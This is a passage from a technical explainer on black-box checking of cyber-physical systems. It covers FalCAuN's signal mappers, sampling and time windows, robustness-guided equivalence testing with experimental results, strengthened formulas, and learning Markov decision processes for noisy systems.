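The tester also fixes the length of a step, say 2 seconds. Each letter sets the pedals for one step, and the mapper reads the outputs once per step, so six letters give samples at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds.

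With four letters there are 4ᵏ words of length k, so 4,096 words cover those ten seconds. Waga's experiments use words of 30 letters, of which there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At a thousandth of a second per run, trying them all would take more than 36 million years. The mapper makes the set of inputs finite, but still far too large to test in full. The learner has to reduce the work further, which it does by treating all words that lead to the same state as one case.

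How a word becomes a signal is a further choice. The simplest way is to hold each value for a whole step. The description of word execution in FalCAuN's *Class SimulinkModel* is slightly different: the tool places the values one step apart and joins them with straight lines, so that going from no throttle to full throttle takes an entire step. (The class also has a setting for the interpolation method.)

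The requirement "speed < 120" needs only two output letters. One of Waga's benchmarks contains nine speed limits, from 100 to 120 in steps of 2.5, and needs ten. According to FalCAuN's *Obsolete CLI interface*, the user writes the limits in a text file with one line per signal, and each line divides that signal's values into ranges. The example there divides three signals into three, four and one ranges, giving twelve possible output letters.

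This file also restricts how a tester can reuse a learned machine. With Waga's nine limits, every speed between 117.5 and 120 maps to the same letter, so a tester can't use the machine to check whether the car stays below 118.

### From seconds to steps

The model checker works with steps, so the tester has to translate the time windows of the requirement. Take always(0, 10) (speed < 120), and write p for "speed < 120". With a 2-second step, the window contains six sampling instants, and the requirement becomes

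p ∧ Xp ∧ X²p ∧ X³p ∧ X⁴p ∧ X⁵p.

X is the "next" operator of LTL, and X²p means that p holds two steps from now. An "eventually" becomes the same list joined by "or". "φ until ψ" becomes a list of cases in which φ and ψ both hold at the first instant, or φ holds at the first two instants and ψ at the second, and so on. Waga writes the example more briefly as □[0,6) p, meaning "always, from step 0 up to but not including step 6". He notes that such windows do not let LTL express anything new.

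The formula grows as the step shrinks, and so does the number of input words:

| Step | Sampling instants in 10 s | Input words over those instants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 6 | 4,096 |
| 1 s | 11 | 4,194,304 |
| 0.1 s | 101 | a number with 61 digits |
| 0.01 s | 1,001 | a number with 603 digits |

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 seconds as the sampling step for all the main models in a yearly competition between falsification tools, so a step that small is not extreme. One requirement there is that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, which at this step means 2,001 instants.

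When a formula with nested time windows is written out step by step, the numbers of steps in the windows multiply. Another of the competition's models is a line of five cars, with one requirement of the form always(0, 65) eventually(0, 30) always(0, 5) φ, where φ means that the last two cars are at least 8 units apart. Written out in full, this requirement contains 196 copies of φ with a 5-second step, 12,276 with a 1-second step, and about 9.8 billion with a 0.01-second step. Nearly all of the 9.8 billion are duplicates, since the requirement spans 100 seconds, which contain only 10,001 instants at that step, and a sensible program stores each distinct copy once. But the automaton that the model checker builds from the formula still has to count steps, and a shorter step increases the number it must count.

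Some time windows are not a multiple of the step. The competition also requires a car that has just shifted into a gear to stay in it for 2.5 seconds. A tester with a 2-second step must round this to 2 seconds, which is too lenient, or 4, which is too strict. The competition's formula defines "just shifted" using a moment between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds ahead. Waga's variant instead uses "next", which means one step later. With the 1-second step in FalCAuN's example command, that is ten times the longest delay the competition's formula allows.

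### What happens between samples

If the car's speed is 118 km/h at second 8, 121 at second 9 and 117 at second 10, a 2-second step that samples at seconds 8 and 10 misses the violation. The problem is worse for gears. A gearbox that shifts into first gear and out again within half a second breaks the 2.5-second rule, but samples taken one second apart may never show first gear.

The simulator also computes the outputs between samples. FalCAuN lets the simulator use a much finer step than that of the input signal, and a call that advances the model by one letter returns the timestamped outputs of the entire run. The mapper can therefore record the highest speed since the last sample instead of the speed at the sampling instant. In the example, the letter for second 10 then reflects the peak of 121. For a lower limit, such as a rule that an aircraft's altitude stays above 0, the mapper should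 record the minimum. The choice is reversed for "eventually", so the tester needs the lowest speed in each step to find out whether the speed ever drops below 20.

FalCAuN can do such calculations in the component that Waga describes in *Class SignalDeriver*, which passes the inputs through unchanged and derives additional output signals from the simulator's output. The output mapper can then use these like any other signal.

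When a requirement combines several signals, the mapper should combine them at each moment before taking a maximum or minimum over the step. For example, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision only if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If the mapper records the smallest horizontal and the smallest vertical distance in each step separately, the two minima may come from different moments and cause a false alarm. The mapper should instead compute the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100) at every moment and record the minimum of that number over the step. This minimum is negative exactly when both distances were below their limits at the same moment.

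Derived signals are also necessary for one of the competition's neural controllers, which keeps a magnet floating at a reference position. The tester chooses the reference, anywhere from 1 to 3. The requirement concerns the moments when

|position − reference| > 0.005 + 0.03 · |reference|,

and demands that the magnet soon settles back within this margin. FalCAuN's text file can only compare one signal with fixed numbers, whereas this condition mixes an output with an input. If the mapper derives the signal |position − reference| − 0.03 · |reference|, a single limit of 0.005 is enough.

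### Inputs that no letter stands for

If a learner's input alphabet contains only full throttle and no throttle, it will never try half throttle. One of the competition's requirements says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Violating it means reaching 35 within those 4 seconds while keeping the engine below 3,000 for the full 30. The team behind ATheNA, another tool in the competition, reverse-engineered the model and used what they learned to steer their search towards an average throttle of 45%. A word made of 0s and 100s can only approximate this by alternating between them, and each burst of full throttle risks pushing the engine over 3,000.

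The tester could add a middle throttle value, but this would increase the alphabet from four letters to six and give nearly 200,000 times as many words of length 30. Waga expects a trade-off between keeping the alphabet small and covering a wider range of signals, and leaves how to choose a good alphabet to future work. He also points out that Breach, the optimisation tool he compares with FalCAuN, may find violations that FalCAuN cannot, because Breach can use any decimal value.

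The step also restricts the inputs, because it sets how often the input can change as well as how often the mapper takes a sample. For the floating magnet, the competition's rules require at least 3 seconds between changes of the reference, while the requirement contains windows of 2 seconds and 1 second. With 3-second letters, the mapper samples the magnet too rarely. Shortening the letters to 1 second fixes this, but most words then break the rules and the tester has to exclude them. Derived signals also help here, since they can summarise what the magnet did during a long letter.

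A more radical option is a symbolic automaton, whose transitions carry conditions such as "throttle above 40" instead of single letters. *FalCAuN* (Waga, 2024) lists handling numeric inputs with symbolic automata as one future direction for the tool, and *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) addresses how to learn such automata.

### When no finite automaton fits

Even with a perfect choice of letters, the car and its mapper may not behave like a finite automaton. A deterministic simulator returns exactly one output word for each input word, but this does not guarantee that the system has finitely many states.

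In a simple example, a robot starts at a gate on a straight track. The letters "forward" and "back" move it one metre, and the output is "past" if it is beyond the gate and "before" otherwise. After k steps back, it needs k + 1 steps forward to get past. If a machine with N states reproduced this behaviour, two of the N + 1 words consisting of 0, 1, 2, ..., N steps back would lead to the same state. From that state, the machine would output "past" after the same number of steps forward, which is wrong for at least one of the two words. No finite machine can therefore give the correct output for words of every length.

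If the tester only cares about words of up to 30 letters, a finite machine always exists, because it can have a separate state for every word it might have read so far. With four letters that is about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ states, far more than any learner could build. In practice the learner builds a much smaller machine that makes some mistakes, and adds states as long as mistakes are found. In Waga's experiments, the average machine size ranged from 20 states for a set of gear requirements to about 1,900 for the largest set of speed requirements. These numbers partly reflect how long the learning loop ran. FalCAuN refuted all twelve gear requirements within about two minutes but failed to refute five of the 36 speed requirements, so the learner probably spent much longer refining its model for speed.

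Waga also measured how far one can trust such a machine. He took ten machines that FalCAuN had learned while checking the 36 speed requirements, and model-checked them against requirements that had played no part in the learning. For "the speed always stays below 90", all ten machines produced a counterexample, and five of the ten were real. For three more complicated requirements, the machines produced 24 counterexamples in total, and none was real. But the car came close to a violation each time, with an average robustness between 3.2 and 4.2 for speed limits of 40 to 90. That's good enough to tell a tester where to look, though not to replace the car. (Waga concludes that the assumptions behind the method's correctness proof do not hold for most cyber-physical systems, and uses it purely for testing.)

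Another way to keep machines small is to use fewer output letters. In *Efficient Black-Box Checking with Specification-Guided Abstraction*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and colleagues merge outputs whose differences don't affect the requirement. For "eventually r", only whether r holds matters. They prove that the merged machine meets the requirement exactly when the original does. On the transmission model, merging made some checks faster and others slower. One drawback is that full merging can hide useful information. A violation of "always (p or q)" needs p and q to fail together, so it is useful to know when only one of them holds, but full merging gives that output the same letter as one in which both hold. A milder version that keeps such outputs apart was faster.

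### Why a confirmed violation is still real

Sampling can hide a real violation or produce a false one. Suppose a car's speed must exceed 100 at some moment in the first ten seconds, and it does so only between two samples, peaking at 103. The sampled outputs violate the requirement although the car met it. Sampling can't produce a false violation of "the speed always stays below 120", because a sample of 120 or more records a moment when the car was too fast.

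Waga's algorithm confirms counterexamples on the sampled outputs, so for requirements with an "eventually" the tester should also check the full recorded signals against the original STL formula. The competition has a similar step, in which participants submit input signals they believe cause violations and Khandait checks whether they do.

A violation confirmed by this check doesn't depend on the approximations. The letters stand for throttle and brake values that the tester was allowed to use, and the simulator computed the car's response to them. The tester used the learned automaton only to choose which word to try. The losses described above can therefore make a tester miss violations, but they can't produce a false report, at least about the simulated car.

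### How FalCAuN fits together

FalCAuN uses LearnLib's learning algorithms and LTSmin's model checker. Every word from the learner, the model checker or the equivalence tester passes through the mapper to the simulator, and the simulator's output returns through the mapper. For equivalence testing, the user can choose random words, the Wp-method (a relative of the W-method) or one of several searches guided by robustness. FalCAuN's package description also lists components that stop equivalence testing after a set time or skip it once every requirement has been refuted.

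Since version 1.0, FalCAuN has mainly been a library that users call from Kotlin or another Java-platform language. The old command line still works, but nobody actively maintains it. According to its home page, FalCAuN supports systems written in Java or in Simulink, a widely used simulation environment. It can therefore test a neural controller if the whole closed loop is modeled in either one. The competition includes two such systems, the floating magnet and a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. FalCAuN was one of eight tools in the 2026 competition. Waga's 2024 list of future directions also includes testing Python classes, in particular neural networks.

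### What a query costs

Frohme and colleagues identify the speed at which the system answers queries as a typical bottleneck of automata learning, and a simulated car answers slowly. A machine with 1,900 states and four letters has 7,600 transitions. If the simulator runs in real time and the learner spends one 30-second run on each transition, learning them takes more than 63 hours. (The transmission model is far quicker than that. FalCAuN's documentation allows a few minutes for the simulation software to start and a few more to refute all the requirements in an example file.)

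The simulator resets at the start of every query and runs the whole word. For example, trying each of the four letters after a 20-letter word takes four runs of 21 steps, or 84 steps in total. If the simulator could save its state after the first 20 steps and return to it, 24 steps would be enough.

A cache avoids some of the repetition. The outputs up to any point depend only on the letters up to that point, so a run of 30 letters also gives the outputs for its 29 shorter prefixes. The tester can store all runs in a tree, as L# already does, and look up a word before running it. The tree stores outputs but not the car's state, so if the first 20 letters of a word are in the tree and the 21st is not, the simulator has to start again from the beginning.

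Caching helps least with equivalence testing, which needs words that have not been run before. Shijubo and colleagues therefore try to save simulations by getting more of the corrections from the model checker.

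## How does robustness guide black-box checking?

Robustness guides the equivalence test. As long as the hypothesis violates the requirement, the model checker supplies words worth running on the car. Once the hypothesis meets the requirement, the tester has to run the car on other words, which may not expose a mistake in the hypothesis. The method diagram in *FalCAuN Poster(RV2024)* (2024) labels this step "Difficult Part!!"

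The usual equivalence tests ignore the requirement. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h. A random word mixes accelerating with braking, so the car rarely gets near the limit. The W-method covers short words thoroughly, but its test suites soon grow too large. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, note that with up to 200 input letters they could run such suites only with at most two free letters in the middle part of each word. These suites can miss a violation that takes ten well-chosen letters.

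Their paper is an earlier version of the study of 77 protocol and controller models described above, and it separates the runs that build hypotheses from the runs that test them. To find a violation, black-box checking needed on average 27.2% of the learning runs and 1.9% of the testing runs that a complete model takes. Stopping early therefore saves mostly equivalence tests. On a car, the remaining tests still take a long time. Shijubo and colleagues point out that an equivalence test takes many simulations, while the learned automata are usually small enough to model-check quickly.

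### Looking for mistakes where violations are likely

Waga observes that if the hypothesis meets the requirement, any word that makes the system violate it must produce different outputs in the system and the hypothesis. Otherwise the hypothesis would violate the requirement too. A search for violations is therefore also a search for mistakes in the hypothesis, and robustness measures how close each word comes to a violation.

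His equivalence test works as follows:

1. Generate a set of input words at random, or take over the words left from the previous equivalence test.
2. Run each word on the system and compare the outputs with the hypothesis. If they differ for some word, return that word to the learner and stop.
3. Compute the robustness of each run, and make a new set of words out of those with the lowest values. Go back to step 2.
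4. If time runs out, report that no difference turned up.

Random equivalence testing is the same procedure with fresh random words in step 3, which makes the two easy to compare.

Waga tries two ways of making the new words. In hill climbing, the program makes 60 variants of each word by replacing one randomly chosen letter, and keeps the five variants with the lowest robustness. The genetic algorithm works with 150 words, favours those with low robustness as parents, mixes the letters of two parents, and occasionally replaces a letter at random. It takes more computation than hill climbing, but its larger and more varied set of words makes it less likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

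### Three rounds on a toy car

Suppose a car starts at rest and each letter lasts one step. "Accelerate" adds 30 km/h if the car is slower than 60 km/h and 16 km/h otherwise. "Coast" subtracts 10 km/h, "brake" subtracts 40 km/h, and the speed can't drop below 0. The requirement is that the speed stay below 120 km/h, and the tester runs words of six letters. Only one of the 729 possible words, six accelerates in a row, violates the requirement.

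The first hypothesis has a single state that always outputs "ok", so it meets the requirement. A hill climber now starts from a random word. In each round it tries all twelve ways of changing one letter, and keeps the word with the lowest robustness:

| Round | Change | Speeds (km/h) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | accelerate, coast, brake, accelerate, brake, accelerate | 30, 20, 0, 30, 0, 30 | 90 |
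| 1 | third letter becomes "accelerate" | 30, 20, 50, 80, 40, 70 | 40 |
| 2 | fifth letter becomes "accelerate" | 30, 20, 50, 80, 96, 112 | 8 |
| 3 | second letter becomes "accelerate" | 30, 60, 76, 92, 108, 124 | −4 |

This takes at most 37 runs, one for the starting word and twelve in each round. Random testing would need 729 runs on average to hit the same word. The last run outputs "over" where the hypothesis predicts "ok", so the word goes to the learner. The refined hypothesis contains the violation, the model checker finds it there, and the system confirms it. (A runtime monitor would have reported it on the spot.)

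A word can also expose a mistake in the hypothesis without violating a requirement. Suppose another requirement on the tester's list mentions 80 km/h, so the outputs also distinguish speeds below 80 from speeds of 80 or more. The best word of round 1 reaches 80 at the fourth step, where the one-state hypothesis predicts a lower speed. The search stops there, at a robustness of 40, and the learner corrects the hypothesis two rounds earlier. If the refined hypothesis still meets the requirement, the next search can continue from the words already found.

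### Scoring a run that stops too early

Many of the requirements say that something must always hold, with no end time, but a run stops after 30 letters. If the speed must stay within 120 and has peaked at 112 when the run stops, it might still exceed 120 later, so the run has no single robustness value. Waga instead assigns it an interval from −∞ to 8. The upper end is 120 − 112, the robustness if the speed never rises above 112, and there is no lower limit because the speed could keep increasing without bound.

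The search minimises the upper end of this interval. If the upper end is negative, the violation is certain however the run continues. To compute the interval, the program gives every predicate at an unrecorded step the range from −∞ to +∞ and applies the usual rules for "and", "or" and the time operators to both ends. The result always contains the exact interval but can be wider. For example, "speed below 120, or speed not below 120" can't have negative robustness at any step, but at an unrecorded step the rules return −∞ to +∞ because they treat the two halves separately.

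The scores can therefore guide the search only if the words are long enough. Suppose that the speed must drop below 20 at some point in the first 40 steps. After 30 steps it might still do so, by any margin, so the upper end is +∞ for every word of 30 letters. These words all have the same score, so the search cannot use it to choose between them.

### How much the guidance adds

Waga compared the three equivalence tests on the automatic-transmission model, using four input letters and words of 30 letters. He ran each combination ten times, with a four-hour limit for each set of requirements. He also ran a plain random sampler, which learns no automaton, to see how hard the requirements were. The table shows the average number of requirements refuted and, in brackets, the average time in minutes.

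| Requirement | Number in set | Random sampling, no learning | Random equivalence tests | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed stays below a limit between 100 and 120 | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 (11) | 8.9 (29) | 9.0 (69) |
| In third gear, the speed is above a limit between 20 and 30 | 5 | 0 | 4.9 (76) | 4.8 (83) | 4.9 (74) |
| At some moment in a window, the speed is outside a narrow band around 55 | 8 | 0 | 8.0 (9) | 8.0 (13) | 8.0 (13) |
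| The speed stays below one limit up to step 26, or is above another at step 28 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 (101) | 5.9 (125) | 6.9 (163) |
| The engine speed is below a high limit, or above a low one a step later | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 (140) | 3.3 (73) | 6.0 (134) |
| A car slower than one limit stays below a higher one for some steps | 36 | 30.0 | 31.0 (6) | 31.0 (12) | 31.0 (8) |
| After a shift, the car stays in gear for one to three steps | 12 | 0 | 12.0 (1) | 12.0 (1) | 12.0 (2) |

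In total, the sampler refuted 38.7 of the 85 requirements on average. Black-box checking refuted 76.8 with random equivalence tests, 73.9 with hill climbing, and 77.8 with the genetic algorithm. So on this model, nearly all of the improvement over the sampler came from learning an automaton and model-checking it. Compared with random tests, the genetic algorithm refuted one more requirement and hill climbing refuted about three fewer.

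The requirement about the band around 55 km/h shows what learning contributes. To violate it, the car has to stay inside the band for the whole window of at least 15 steps, using only full throttle, full brake, both or neither. The sampler never found a violation, while all three versions of black-box checking found one every time, for all eight variants, in about ten minutes. Once the automaton describes how the pedals move the speed in and out of the band, the model checker can find a long sequence of inputs that keeps the speed inside it.

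Waga nevertheless prefers the genetic algorithm, because it is the most consistent. Random equivalence tests sometimes fail badly. In a smaller version of the sixth set, with eight requirements, they refuted 7.2 on average with a standard deviation of 2.4. Only one pattern fits those two numbers: nine runs refuted all eight requirements, and one run refuted none. The genetic algorithm refuted all eight every time, in about four minutes. (The average times for random tests are hard to interpret in such cases. For a set of twelve requirements the average is 288 minutes, which is longer than the four-hour limit. Waga attributes these averages to outliers.)

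This consistency takes some extra time on easy requirements, usually a few minutes. For the nine speed limits in the first row, though, the average time rose from 11 minutes to 69, while the average number falsified rose by 0.2.

### Where guidance fails

Hill climbing did worst on the engine-speed requirements, of which it refuted only about half as many as random tests did. One of them requires that whenever the engine turns at 4,000 revolutions per minute or more, it still turns faster than 600 a step later. To violate it, the engine has to slow from at least 4,000 to 600 or less in one step. The formula requires the speed to be below 4,000 now or above 600 a step later, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of two margins, 4,000 minus the current speed and the speed a step later minus 600.

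An engine that holds 2,300 has margins of 1,700 and 1,700. An engine that holds 3,900 is nearly fast enough for the first half of the violation, but it scores worse because its margins are 100 and 3,300. The score improves only if the engine speeds up and then slows down sharply, and changing a single letter may cause only one of these changes. Waga warns that hill climbing can get stuck in such local optima, where every small change makes the score worse. Random testing doesn't have this problem, and the genetic algorithm was able to escape the local optima.

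In other cases the score doesn't change at all. One example is the requirement that the car is always faster than 20 km/h in third gear. For a car in second gear, the robustness is the larger of two numbers, the distance between the gears (1) and the speed minus 20. The result is 1 at 5, 10 or 20 km/h, so the search can't use it to tell whether the car should go faster or slower, and it behaves much like a random search. This did little harm in the experiment, since all three equivalence tests refuted nearly all five requirements of this kind, but the guidance doesn't explain that success.

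A more basic limitation is that words with low robustness are more likely than others to expose a mistake in the hypothesis only if the system violates the requirement. Robustness also depends only on the system and the requirement, not on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis already describes hard acceleration correctly and its remaining mistakes concern what happens after braking, a search for high speeds will keep running words full of hard acceleration. These words have low robustness but expose no mistakes, because the hypothesis predicts every output, whereas random words would at least test other behavior.

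### One hypothesis for many requirements

The hypothesis describes the car, not the requirement, so a tester can check many requirements against it. Waga wants this because engineers often have a loose idea in mind, such as "a slow car shouldn't suddenly become fast", but don't know the exact numbers to put into the formula, so they would rather try a whole family of formulas.

His loop keeps a list of the requirements it hasn't yet refuted and model-checks the hypothesis against each in turn. If a counterexample is real, the loop records it and removes the requirement from the list. If it is spurious, the learner corrects the hypothesis before the loop continues, so the same mistake can't affect the checks of the other requirements. When the hypothesis meets every requirement left on the list, the loop starts the search for low robustness, guided by one remaining requirement after another,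 until some word exposes a difference between the hypothesis and the system.

To see how the cost grows, he gave the loop sets of different sizes from the family about slow cars. With the genetic algorithm, the average times were:

| Requirements in the set | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Minutes | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

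Checking eighteen requirements took no longer than checking two. Once the automaton is accurate enough to refute one requirement, the model checker often finds counterexamples to several others immediately, and each takes a single run to confirm. The optimisation tool Breach starts afresh for each formula, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of formulas.

These requirements all concern the speed of the car over a few steps, so an automaton that is accurate for one is likely to be accurate for the next. When Waga used finished automata from this family for formulas of a different shape, the counterexamples were near misses, as described above. He suggests treating such an automaton as a starting point that needs further corrections. For similar cars rather than similar requirements, he points to adaptive model checking, which starts from the model of an earlier version.

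### Asking for more than the requirement

Shijubo and colleagues leave the equivalence test unchanged but try to use it less often. When the hypothesis meets the requirement, they check it against a stronger formula, which is one that only runs meeting the requirement can satisfy. A stronger formula is easier to violate, so the hypothesis may well violate it. If it does, the model checker returns a word to run.

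They produce stronger formulas by rewriting parts of the original:

| Part of the requirement | Stronger version |
|---|---|
| A or B | A and B |
| eventually A, within a window | eventually A, within a shorter part of the window |
| eventually A, within a window | always A, within the same window |
| always A, within a window | always A, within a longer window around it |
| eventually A, without a time limit | A again and again forever, or A forever from some moment on, or always A |
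| A until B, without a time limit | always A, and B again and again forever |

The same changes work inside a larger formula, except that "not" reverses their direction, so strengthening "not A" requires weakening A. Since "always A" means "not eventually not A", this reversal also explains why strengthening an "always" means growing its window, while strengthening an "eventually" means shrinking it.

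Suppose that the car must stay below 100 km/h from step 2 to step 5. The hypothesis meets this requirement but predicts that some word brings the car to 100 at step 12. Model-checking the original requirement would never bring up that word, because step 12 is outside the window. If the window runs to step 17, the prediction becomes a counterexample. The tester runs the word on the car, and there are two possible outcomes:

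- The car stays below 100. The hypothesis was wrong about this word, and one run has produced a correction that might otherwise have taken thousands.
- The car does reach 100. It has violated the stronger formula, but nobody required that formula, so this isn't a fault. The program takes the formula off its list and tries a weaker one in a later round.

Each round begins by checking the hypothesis against the original requirement, and the search succeeds only if it finds a violation of that requirement. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, the program tries the strongest formulas still on the list. If none of them leads to a correction of the hypothesis, the program falls back on the ordinary equivalence test.

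If a formula is far too strong, the car violates it as well, and the run reveals no mistake in the hypothesis. If it is barely stronger than the original, the hypothesis probably meets it. Shijubo and colleagues therefore start with a much stronger formula and halve its distance from the original each time. For the window from step 2 to step 5 and runs of up to 30 steps, the program first removes the time limits. It then tries windows that run from step 1 and from step 2 to the end, followed by windows from step 2 to steps 17, 11, 8 and 6.

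### What the stronger formulas save

Shijubo and colleagues tested the idea on the transmission model, with one-second steps and the same four letters. Their baseline was Waga's method with the genetic algorithm, and their version added the stronger formulas. They ran both 50 times on each of five requirements, with a limit of four hours per run.

| Requirement | Minutes, baseline | Minutes, with stronger formulas | Simulations, baseline | Simulations, with stronger formulas | Timeouts (baseline / stronger) |
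|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 100 up to second 26, or above 75 at second 28 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 9,471 | 6,665 | 0 / 0 |
| Engine speed below 4,770, or above 600 a second later | 78.7 | 54.9 | 27,363 | 19,066 | 13 / 5 |
| Fourth gear now or within two seconds, or engine speed below 4,775 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 6,306 | 6,069 | 1 / 1 |
| Gear above second, or first gear until the speed is above 30 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2,324 | 957 | 0 / 0 |
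| Within three seconds, engine speed below 4,000 or speed above 100 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2,003 | 1,785 | 0 / 0 |

The average time is lower with the stronger formulas in every row, by 5% to 66%. The real difference in the second row is larger than the averages show, because the baseline timed out in 13 of 50 runs, compared with 5 for the stronger formulas. The averages must exclude these timeouts, since counting them as four-hour runs would have produced larger standard deviations than those reported.

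Each simulation here takes about a sixth of a second, including the program's other work between simulations. The saving in the first row would matter much more on a simulator that runs in real time. At 30 seconds per run, going from 9,471 simulations to 6,665 would cut the total time from 79 hours to 56.

The biggest gain was on the requirement with an "until", for which the program generated just four stronger formulas. Shijubo and colleagues credit these with steering the learner towards a useful automaton. For the first two requirements, the program generated many formulas by stretching the windows. Checking them all takes time, but this hardly mattered because the original requirements were so hard to refute. It did matter for the last requirement, which is easy to refute. There, the number of simulations fell by 11% but the time by only 5%, because model checking used some of the time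 saved.

They propose two improvements. A binary search over the stronger formulas would reduce the number to check, which matters for long requirements with many time operators. The program could also change the numbers in the predicates, for example from "speed below 100" to "speed below 95". That would allow much smaller steps than changing "or" to "and" and bring in some of the information that robustness uses.

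### The trouble with "or"

Among the harder requirements, the one about fourth gear improved least, with only 4% fewer simulations. It is violated when the engine runs at 4,775 rpm or more while the car stays out of fourth gear for two seconds. Shijubo and colleagues explain that violating most of the stronger formulas still requires both conditions at almost the same time, so these formulas are nearly as hard to violate as the original and seldom help.

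The same difficulty causes the hill climber's trouble with engine speeds, where progress on the smaller of the two margins does not show. It also explains why Matsumoto and colleagues did better with their milder way of merging outputs, which still shows when only one side of an "or" has failed. In the fourth-gear requirement, the learner could then record how the engine reaches 4,775 and, separately, how the car stays out of fourth gear, before encountering a run that does both.

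FalCAuN's core package includes tools for combining these ideas. It has equivalence tests that choose words using a cost function, such as robustness, and a component that changes the formulas during checking.

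## How does the method change when the system behaves randomly?

The basic loop assumes that the system responds to the same input word in the same way every time. Sensor noise breaks this assumption, and so does a neural controller that picks its actions at random from a probability distribution. Suppose three accelerate inputs in a row take a car over 120 km/h in about three runs out of ten. L* keeps a single output letter for this word in its table, and either letter is wrong in some runs. Two prefixes that lead to the same state can get different rows by chance, so the learner adds states that don't exist. If the model checker returns a counterexample and the car doesn't violate the requirement when tested on it, the counterexample may be spurious, or the violation may not have happened in that run.

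If the randomness comes from a simulator, the tester can fix the seed of its random number generator. Every run then contains the same noise, and the basic loop works again. The violations it finds are real, but the tester can't tell from them how often such violations would occur. For a noisy system, that frequency matters more than whether a violation is possible at all, so the tester instead looks for the inputs that make a violation most probable.

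### Markov decision processes and strategies

The method models a randomly behaving system as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Like a Mealy machine, an MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state and a list of input letters. But the current state and input letter determine only the probability of each possible next state. Each state has an output letter, which the tester sees when the system enters that state.

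Suppose a noisy camera makes a car drift within its lane. The tester builds the road one section at a time, and each section is straight or bends left or right.

| Position of the car | Next section of road | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| centre | any | left or right, 50% each |
| left | bends right | out of the lane 20%, centre 80% |
| left | straight or bends left | centre |
| right | bends left | out of the lane 20%, centre 80% |
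| right | straight or bends right | centre |

Once the car leaves the lane, it stays out. If the tester fixes four sections in advance, the best choice is something like straight, right, straight, right. The car is on the wrong side half the time at each bend, so it leaves the lane with probability 0.1 per bend, or 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in total. A tester who watches where the car drifts before picking each bend raises the probability to 0.2 per bend, or 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in total.

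A rule that picks the next letter based on what has happened so far is called a strategy. The aim is now to find the strategy that makes a violation most probable. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) points out that ordinary black-box checking is a special case, because the maximum probability of a violation in a deterministic system is either 0 or 1.

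If the probabilities are known, a probabilistic model checker can compute the best strategy. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard calculation. Let Vᵢ(s) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s within i steps. V₀ is 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, and

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over letters a of Σᵣ P(s, a, r) · Vᵢ(r),

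where P(s, a, r) is the probability that letter a leads from s to r. In the example, V₁ is 0.2 for left and right and 0 for centre, so V₂(centre) is 0.2. Then V₃(left) = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36, and V₄(centre) is 0.36 as well, as it should be. The letters that give the maximum at each step make up the strategy.

### Learning a process from frequencies

With a black box, the tester has to estimate both the states and the probabilities. Bernhard Aichernig and Martin Tappler do this with a method that Shijubo and colleagues call ProbBlackReach. It looks for a strategy that reaches a given output, such as a crash, within a set number of steps:

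1. Run random input words on the system and store the results in a tree, with a count on every branch.
2. Merge nodes whose output frequencies are similar enough to come from the same state. This gives a hypothesis in the form of an MDP.
3. Use the probabilistic model checker PRISM to compute the best strategy for the hypothesis.
4. Run this strategy on the system, but replace some of its choices with random letters. Add the new runs to the tree and go back to step 2.

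At first, 75% of the letters are chosen at random. In most of the experiments, this share shrinks by 5% of its current value each round, so it is below 4% by the sixtieth round.

The strategy in step 4 depends on the current state, which can't be observed in a black box. So the program runs the hypothesis alongside the system and uses the system's outputs to track the current state in the hypothesis. This works if, from any given state, the states that the same letter can lead to all have different outputs. An MDP with this property is called "deterministic", even though its transitions can be random. The lane example has this property because the tester can always see where the car went.

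After the last round, the program runs the final strategy many times without random letters and counts how often it succeeds. This way of estimating a probability is called statistical model checking. *Probabilistic verification for "black-box" systems* (2005) is an early treatment for black boxes and generalises earlier work by Sen and colleagues. PRISM also computes a probability, but only for the hypothesis. For a message server that could crash, the probability of a crash in fewer than 11 steps was as high as 0.724 in some of the learned models, while the true maximum was 0.651.

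ProbBlackReach learns from the runs its current strategy produces. If an early strategy is mediocre, most of the later data comes from the same part of the system, and the search can get stuck there. To address this, ProbBBC, a method by Shijubo and colleagues, uses a learner that chooses which experiments to run. ProbBBC also accepts any safety property in LTL, not just a target to reach.

*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L* to systems that behave randomly. The learner keeps the observation table of L*, but each entry records how often each output appeared, such as 15 times for one output and 15 times for another. It treats two rows as different only if their frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, and it collects more runs wherever an entry has too little data. Tappler and colleagues found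 it more accurate than learning from a predetermined set of runs, given the same amount of test data.

### Checking a prediction with 5,000 runs

Once ProbBBC has a hypothesis, PRISM computes the best strategy and predicts how often it will succeed. Shijubo and colleagues test this prediction by running the strategy 5,000 times, whereas one run would be enough to confirm or refute a prediction in the deterministic loop.

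Suppose the hypothesis is the lane model above, which predicts 0.36 for four sections of road, and the real car leaves the lane in 1,500 of the 5,000 runs. The estimate is 0.30. For N runs, the probability that an estimate is off by ε or more is at most

δ = 2e^(−2Nε²).

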